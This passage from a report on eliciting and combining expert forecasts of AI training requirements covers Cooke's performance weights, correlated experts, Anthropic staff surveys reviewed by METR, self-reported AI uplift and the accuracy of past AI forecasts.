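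The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to very low probabilities, which is an advantage only if those probabilities are meaningful. For a factor above 1,000, the panel's probabilities are 0.6%, 0.9% and 71%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 5%. If A had said one in a million instead of 0.6%, the result would fall to 0.3%, while the ordinary average would stay at about 24%. A's 0.6% came from the tail of a curve that the team chose, so it isn't reliable enough to affect the result that much.

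Even a team that wants only a central estimate should ask for full distributions. Cooke and colleagues describe a question that asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella*. The 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their linear pool was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 seed questions, the average of the medians was typically off by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as much as the median of a performance-weighted pool. An arithmetic average is especially sensitive to outliers, so a geometric mean of the medians might have done better.

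### Do performance weights work?

Performance weights nearly always look good on the seed questions used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested them on questions that weren't used to set them. For each of 14 studies, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. According to Cooke's reply, performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

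Cooke objected that removing one seed biases the test. If the removed seed is one that an expert got badly wrong, the expert's score goes up, so the new weights favour the experts who will predict it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times in ten. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. When one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the test makes the combination look about 90 times worse than it is.

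Cooke's own test in 2008 used 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each. For each study, he set the weights using half of the seeds, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins; for 20 or more it is about 0.005. The two halves of a study also share the same experts, so it is fairer to count studies. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Some of the losses were severe. In one, the combined score for performance weights was less than 1/300 of the score for equal weights.

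Later tests were larger, and most favored performance weights. Colson and Cooke review two by Lin and Cheng, only one of which found a significant advantage for performance weights. They also report that Eggstaff and colleagues found a significant advantage after trying every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 26 of Colson and Cooke's own 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues extended the set.

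Performance weights typically improve only modestly on equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's studies, they scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the seeds used to set them, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out seeds. The gain was smaller still when the best expert on the panel had a calibration score below 0.05. All of the gain comes from information. Across the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-out seeds was lower for performance weights (0.43) than for equal weights (0.54). Both are acceptable, but a team that cares most about avoiding false confidence has little reason to prefer performance weights.

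The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of it, depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate the method but not any particular set of weights.

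Experts can differ in skill even when their weights are unstable. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study. If the apparent differences in skill were just noise, the real panel's average calibration would exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the experts in about a fifth of the studies may have been interchangeable.

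Clemen also asked whether the method rewards honest answers to each question. Cooke replies that scoring questions one at a time has its own problems. He imagines two forecasters. The first gives chances of rain that are exactly right on average. With the second, it never rains when the forecast is 45% or below and always rains when it is 55% or above. The second gets a better score under a standard question-by-question rule, despite being badly calibrated. That is a fair reason to score calibration over a whole set of questions, although the second forecaster is also more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. However, Cooke's method guarantees a reward for honesty only over a long series of questions, and most experts answer 10 or 20.

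Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research supporting it, so more independent tests would help. Colson and Cooke tested only weights based on average information across questions, although analysts more often use information on the individual question, as in the table above.

The seeds are more useful for excluding B than for choosing between A and C. If the team drops B and weights the others equally, the median is about 130 and the chance of a factor above 1,000 is 36%. With full performance weights, that chance is 1%, but the seeds can't justify being nearly certain that A is right. A reasonable compromise is to publish the equally weighted pool of everyone who passes the cut-off, alongside the pool of the whole panel. The team should choose the cut-off before it sees the answers to the main question. Weights based only on judgement, like those the AI Futures Project gave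 its methods, should also be set before then.

### Experts who share their evidence

Averaging helps when experts' errors cancel. If the true factor is 1,000, A is off by 1.5 orders of magnitude and B and C by one each, but their geometric mean is off by only half an order. If the true factor is 10, all three are too high, and the geometric mean is off by 1.5 orders, the same as their average error. *Forecasting* (2020) makes the general point that the error of an average is never larger than the experts' average error, and is smaller only when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth.

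Experts who read the same reports tend to miss on the same side. Suppose each expert's error on a logarithmic scale has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* experts then has

variance of the error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't. A panel of *n* experts is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to slightly less than two. If one expert is typically off by a factor of ten, the average of ten independent experts is off by a factor of about 2. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by a factor of more than 5.

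The size of the correlation is hard to know. Cooke and colleagues mention work by Wilson and Farrow on older studies, in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. Those panels covered established fields with plenty of data, while AI forecasters rely on a few widely read models. A team could estimate the correlation from the seeds, but a measured value of 0.5 on 20 seeds is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. Depending on the true value, a panel of any size could be worth at most somewhere between 1.3 and nearly 14 independent experts.

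Dependence between experts distorts the combined result most when a team treats each expert's distribution as an independent measurement. The usual way to combine independent measurements is to multiply the curves, which for this panel gives a 90% range of 22 to 290. That is narrower than any one expert's range, and nothing the three experts said justifies it. Equal weights cause less distortion, but they still count a popular source many times. If eight of ten experts base their answers on one published forecast, that forecast gets 80% of the weight. Performance weights don't fix this, because experts who copy a good forecaster all get high scores.

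A simple remedy is to ask experts what influenced them most, group those who relied on the same source, and average within each group before averaging across groups. In the example, if the other two experts also share a source, the popular forecast's weight falls from 80% to 50%. The groups will be rough, and some people who read the same forecast will have checked it carefully, so the team should also report the ungrouped result.

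### When answers differ by orders of magnitude

A's and C's medians differ by a factor of more than 300. Before combining them, the team has to find out whether A and C disagree about AI or answered different questions, because an average of answers to two different questions doesn't answer either one. In METR's pilot survey, for instance, some participants took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI and others didn't.

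The team can check by asking each expert to describe the imagined training run in their own words, including what data the developers have, how they adapt the algorithms and what work the finished coder does. The team then changes one condition at a time. Suppose C assumed the developers would run short of data, and lowers the median from 10,000 to 1,000 when told that data is unlimited, while A's stays at 30. The gap shrinks from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 1.5, so the data assumption accounted for about 40% of it. The team should state in the question how much data is available and ask everyone again.

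If A and C still disagree after that, comparing their forecasts of a near-term experiment may show which fact they disagree about, such as whether performance on long tasks keeps improving with compute. If they agree on every such forecast but still give very different factors, they may be reading the question differently in a way nobody has noticed yet.

Some researchers would combine experts' distributions only if a policy decision required it, a view Cooke attributes to Morgan. A single distribution is useful when somebody needs one probability for a calculation and the experts have answered the same question. The linear pool suits this purpose because it widens when the experts disagree. The individual curves should still appear beside it, because a wide pool can mean either that each expert was very unsure or that confident experts disagreed.

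Separate distributions are better than a pooled one when the experts' views would lead to different decisions. If effective compute grows 50× a year, A's median factor would be reached in about ten months and C's in about 28. A regulator that needs five years to prepare doesn't have enough time on either view, so it can use the pool without losing much. One that needs 18 months has enough time only if C is right. The pool's median of 110 corresponds to about 14 months, and a regulator given only that figure couldn't tell that its decision depends on which expert to believe. The team should give that regulator both distributions, the assumption that separates them and the experiment most likely to show which is wrong.

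## Asking a developer's own staff about its models

Experts outside the AI companies have to work from public models, which can be months behind the best ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October, and had released none of them by early November. Its staff were already using unreleased models in their research. A developer's staff also know the jobs that its safety thresholds refer to. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns replacing an entry-level researcher at the company, and few outsiders know what that job involves.

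Developers ask their staff how close a model is to a threshold and how much AI speeds up their own work. Neither question is about compute, so the answers alone can't give a training requirement. They can help show how far today's models are from an automated coder, and the AI Futures Project starts its uplift calculation from this kind of answer.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

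Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in its February 2026 risk report, had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. It relied on the survey because the model did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months. Respondents were told to assume modest improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks.

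The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people chose it and five chose something else. Anthropic then messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

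Checking odd answers is good practice and part of the IDEA protocol, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a more capable model. If two of the 16 people misread the question in one direction and two in the other, a follow-up like Anthropic's would correct the two mistakes that make the model look dangerous and leave the two that make it look safe. People may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

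Even without the follow-up problem, the result would be consistent with a high risk. Sixteen people who each think the chance is 45% give the same answer as sixteen who think it is 1%, and a safety decision depends on the difference. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage, and it also wanted a larger sample. If the 16 were a random sample of staff and none thought the model would probably meet the threshold, up to 17% of all staff could still think so (the 95% upper limit).

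The wording was a smaller problem. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and said the table containing the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Both could have made people more likely to say that the model fell short.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly for other reasons. It had run its own tests on the model, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR also thought the threshold left out an important case. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become much faster without AI replacing researchers entirely.

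### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting on acceleration as well as replacement. It wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Given this uncertainty, "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

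KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

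METR also studied the acceleration directly. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

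METR published its findings on 5 November. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

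The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's models it covers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

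METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, AI would supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

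Small differences in this estimate become very large when converted to effective compute, because the AI Futures Project's model assumes the capabilities index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 50× a year, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would imply growth of 50¹·⁹, or about 1,700× a year. At the ends of METR's wider range, 1.1 and 2.9, the growth would be about 74× and 85,000×. Even 1,700× is hard to believe, because if training compute still grows 5× a year, better algorithms would have to cut the required compute by about 340× a year, far above the 50× at the top of Ho's interval. Either Anthropic's earlier growth was slower than 50×, or the index is now rising faster than effective compute can explain. A faster pace would change when the automated coder arrives, but not how much compute it would take to produce one with GPT-6.2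 Astra's algorithms.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has to treat the 80% as the judgement of a small expert panel, without seeing the panel's most important reasons.

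### Why 12 times and 1.9 times differ

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for themselves. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering and because one person's speed is different from the company's.

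Both figures could be correct. The 12 compares a person's speed with AI to their speed without it. The 1.9 compares how fast Anthropic's models improve now with how fast they improved in an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. If that earlier help had made progress 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI, today's progress would be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI.

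Most of the remaining difference could come from waiting. AI may help a researcher set up an experiment in an afternoon, but the experiment still has to run. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model goes on waiting for computers, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. Then

overall speed = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

The figure of one half is invented, so the match with METR's figure is not evidence that it is right. But if it is right, even infinitely fast staff could only double the pace.

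People also do different work when each task takes less time. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If they compare the time they now spend with how long the same work would have taken unaided, they count experiments they would never have done. Suppose a researcher tests 12 ideas in the time one used to take, and would previously have tested only the best. If the second-best idea is worth half as much as the best, the third a third as much, and so on, the 12 ideas together are worth only 3.1 times as much as the best.

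Counts of code have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before the company used coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than two for researchers, if each line is as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree, and the condition may not hold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found the code its Claude models wrote in late 2025 somewhat worse than code written by its staff.

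A staff survey can avoid some of this confusion by describing a trade between AI assistance and faster work, which makes people consider their whole job, including the parts where AI doesn't help. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that a model called Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation, that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely, and Anthropic also thinks the true figure is somewhat below four. The trade resembles the definition of an automated coder, which also depends on what a company would give up to keep its AI.

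### Testing people's estimates of their own speed

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes METR's 2025 trial, which tested whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, broke the larger ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had taken. Because the estimates came before the random draw, METR could compare actual times with expected times in both groups of tasks.

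The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. When METR allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the study, which gives the results:

| Estimate or measurement | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
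| Developers' belief after the study | 20% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers' estimates hardly changed after they did the work. They believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Slack polls' 12 by 1.5 leaves 8, which is still far above 1.9. An error as large as the one in the trial would therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from the difference in what the figures measure, or from a much larger error in the polls.

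The trial is a poor guide to the effect of AI in late 2026. The developers knew their code very well, so AI had less to contribute, and the tools have changed a lot since then. In the trial, AI mostly helped people inside a code editor. By 2026, one Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Tom's Hardware reports a test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic ran the test itself and nobody has audited the result, but an improvement of that size makes it unlikely that AI still slows such developers down.

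METR revisited the question with new data on software developers, which it mentions in its February 2026 progress report (METR (2026)). By then, a trial of this design had a selection problem. Random assignment makes people do many of their tasks without AI, so those who depend on it may refuse to take part or may leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a software developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes four of them five times as fast and has no effect on the other six. The total time falls from 10 hours to 6.8, an uplift of about 1.5. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no uplift. Such selection could be one reason METR thinks the study behind the AI Futures Project's 1.2× figure was biased downward.

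As AI tools improve, fewer developers will agree to work without them. A company could instead assign tasks at random to its newest model or to one from a year earlier, which staff would resist less. That comparison would show how much the uplift from AI had grown, but not the total uplift.

### Which way the biases push

The developers in METR's trial had no obvious reason to flatter the tools, so their error probably came from enthusiasm and faulty memory, without any pressure from an employer. Anthropic's staff have other reasons to give high answers. Many laboratory employees own shares in their company, and Anthropic planned to offer its shares to the public in November 2026. Loyal employees may also want their company's product to look good. Colleagues can see each other's emoji votes on Slack, so the polls lacked the private first answers that all four elicitation protocols require.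 The people most excited about AI are probably also the most likely to vote.

A few extreme answers may have raised the average too, since nine votes for 3 and one for 93 also average 12. Something similar may have happened in an Anthropic survey. LessWrong forum user wunan, citing one of the company's system cards, writes that the heaviest users of AI reported a median uplift of 2× but a mean above 3×.

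Staff have the opposite incentive in the threshold survey. If they say that a model could replace a junior researcher, the company may need costly safeguards, and they could see from the survey's title what was at stake. So the same employee can have reasons to give a high answer about uplift and a low one about the threshold. A study team that applies the same discount for "company optimism" to both answers will make one of them less accurate.

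Even so, staff know things that outsiders can't find out. The private estimate in Anthropic's August report, just below two, was close to the figure that METR reached in November. This agreement is only modest support for the estimate, since both figures relied partly on the company's own benchmarks, but the estimate did come from an analysis of data, unlike the Slack figure, which came from emoji responses. METR also learned things from its interviews that a benchmark score can't show, such as which experiments people used to skip. Researchers described early signs that models might soon make important contributions to training on their own. Staff seem most useful for reporting specifics, such as what they give the model to do, where it fails and what they spend their time waiting for. Giving a single number for total uplift is much harder, because they have to imagine working without AI.

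Knowing about the bias can also change people's answers. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, and its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it studied. METR suspects that the staff were thinking of its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual productivity. They may be better calibrated than the others, or they may just have learned to answer cautiously.

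### Whether the trend survives the bias

A biased measure can still show change correctly if the bias stays the same. Suppose people always overstate their uplift by a factor *b*:

reported uplift = *b* × true uplift

When the team divides one year's reported uplift by the previous year's, *b* cancels. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads 10% too high still correctly shows a 5% drop in someone's weight.

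Anthropic's figures seem to show a steep trend:

| Date | Who answered | AI they used | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 130 staff in a survey | Mythos Preview | 4× (median) |
| A few months before October 2026 | Staff | Mythos 5 | About 6× |
| October 2026 | Staff in Slack polls | Best internal model | 12× (average) |

Reported uplift tripled from March to October, a doubling time of about 4.4 months. If *b* was constant, true uplift grew at the same rate, whatever its level.

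The argument works for uplift but not for the extra speed that AI provides (uplift minus one), which the AI Futures Project uses in its calculation. The reported extra speed rose from 3 to 11, doubling every 3.7 months. If people overstated their uplift by a factor of two on both dates, the true uplift was 2× and then 6×, so the extra speed rose from 1 to 5, doubling every 3 months. Exaggerating uplift by a constant factor would therefore make the growth in extra speed look slower than it was.

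However, there is little reason to think the bias was constant. The March figure is a median from a survey, the October figure is an average from emoji votes, and the voters and wording were probably different too. The exaggeration would have to triple to account for the whole rise. That would be surprising if the same people had answered the same question twice, but it is quite possible with two different polls.

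METR's survey of technical workers avoids that problem, because the same people answered for different dates with the same wording. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people who believe AI has improved a lot may work backwards from that belief and give a low figure for the past. METR also looked at some public outputs and thought the highest estimates were probably overstated.

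The bias can also change over time for reasons that better wording won't remove. After five months without writing code, someone is less able to judge how long a task would take by hand. An employee's financial interest may grow as a share sale approaches. Publicity about the 2025 trial could have the opposite effect if more people start to discount their own impressions, as METR's staff seem to have done.

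A company could track the drift by privately asking the same employees the same question every few months and running a small randomised trial alongside each survey. Suppose staff reported uplifts of 4× in March and 12× in October, and the trials showed that they had overstated them by factors of 1.5 and 2. The true uplifts would be about 2.7× and 6×, so uplift would have grown by a factor of 2.25 instead of 3.

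## How accurate expert judgement about AI has been

Nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of a training requirement, but forecasts of benchmark scores, chip prices and company revenue can be checked once their deadlines pass. Several groups of forecasters now have a track record on these questions. If a group has misjudged the pace of AI for years, that is a reason to doubt its estimates of how much training an automated coder would need.

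### Results by group

The 2022 existential risk tournament allows a direct comparison of experts with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. On four questions about AI, progress was much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

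| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts therefore did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median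 of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

Superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters, recruited through the prediction platform Hypermind, underestimated progress more than any other group. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus forecasting site were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

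The most recent scorecard is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the standing panel, of which Todd is a member. The FrontierMath forecasts in the table come from Murphy and colleagues (2025).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts 75% and public 50%, both by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
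| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panelists 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasts were even further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. Todd had predicted a top score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in every group, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

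Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though "only a little". Events that the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long as predicted. That error is small only compared with the underestimates. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

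### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

The choice of questions can make forecasters look accurate, or make it look as if they expected progress to be slower or faster than it was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media, and they were not typical of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

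| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

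These forecasters were very accurate on the first two benchmarks, but their revenue forecasts were too low by nearly half, and their forecasts of public concern were about three times too high. The training needed for an automated coder depends on how benchmark scores relate to useful work, so an expert estimating it needs more than good forecasts of the scores.

Some of the misses come from the figures the organisers supplied. The revenue question gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the number they saw, and it actually grew about 4.8-fold from the true figure. Their forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 for revenue, but only 1.4 for growth.

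Correcting the baseline reverses the verdict on forecasts of the share of work done with AI. LEAP's organisers showed panelists a baseline of 2% for late 2024, but a later version of the same research implied 4.1%. A panelist who predicted 4% therefore expected the share to double. If the revised baseline is right, the share rose by a factor of only about 1.4, so these panelists expected too much growth from a starting point that was too low. A study team that gives experts a figure for GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute could cause the same kind of error if the figure is wrong.

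The scoring date also affects the result, because a forecast that is too low can fail before its deadline, while one that is too high can't. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and AI reaches 94% in September, the forecast is already wrong. Forecasts that were too slow will therefore make up a larger share of the misses in a scorecard published in October than in one published in January. Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks this may turn out too high, but it can't count as a miss yet. The errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are so large that timing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

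A forecast's grade can depend on which version of it is checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the project's scenario of very rapid AI progress with METR's time horizon for coding at 80% success. On that measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the central trajectory of the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project first published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario (about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion), but its valuation was behind.

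AI researchers' record also depends on the question. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at forecasts that 352 researchers had made six years earlier about 32 milestones, and judged their overall expectations "just right". But in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm the proof, which may take years, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. The same proof would make the LEAP forecast look reasonable, since its median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

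Accuracy on near-term questions also doesn't show who is right about the distant future. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later. A harder test will come in 2030, when one tournament question will be settled by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%, but Hadshar reports that only five specialists answered, so the result will be weak evidence about specialists in general.

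### Forecasts of compute prices and spending

The tournament questions most closely related to training requirements were about the price of computing and the cost of the largest training run. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest run to cost $35 million. For 2025, Cotra assumed a $1 billion run in her original report and put the price of computing at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in her 2022 update.

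Both price forecasts were too pessimistic. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with an Epoch AI estimate for 2023, which was already higher than both. The superforecasters' figure was therefore at least five times too low, and the estimate lay outside their 90% interval. Their forecast differed from Cotra's partly because the tournament asked about retail prices.

The superforecasters also expected too little spending. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra, released in 2023, cost about $190 million, more than five times their forecast for 2024. Cotra expected too much. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, cost roughly half a billion dollars, about half of what she had predicted. These are outsiders' estimates, and companies may have done more expensive runs that they never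 announced.

Multiplying the superforecasters' forecast of FLOP per dollar by their forecast of spending gives a largest training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used about twice as much, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The forecast came this close because the superforecasters expected too little spending but too many FLOP per dollar, and the two errors partly cancelled. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost implies about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, well below their figure, since companies pay for more than the bare chip and never use its full speed. The close match also depends on the deadline, because Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

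The forecasters' written reasons help explain the errors. Some used old price data and unknowingly predicted that future computing would cost more than it already did. To forecast spending, many estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. A briefing with up-to-date figures could have prevented the mistake about prices, but would have done less to correct the multiplier.

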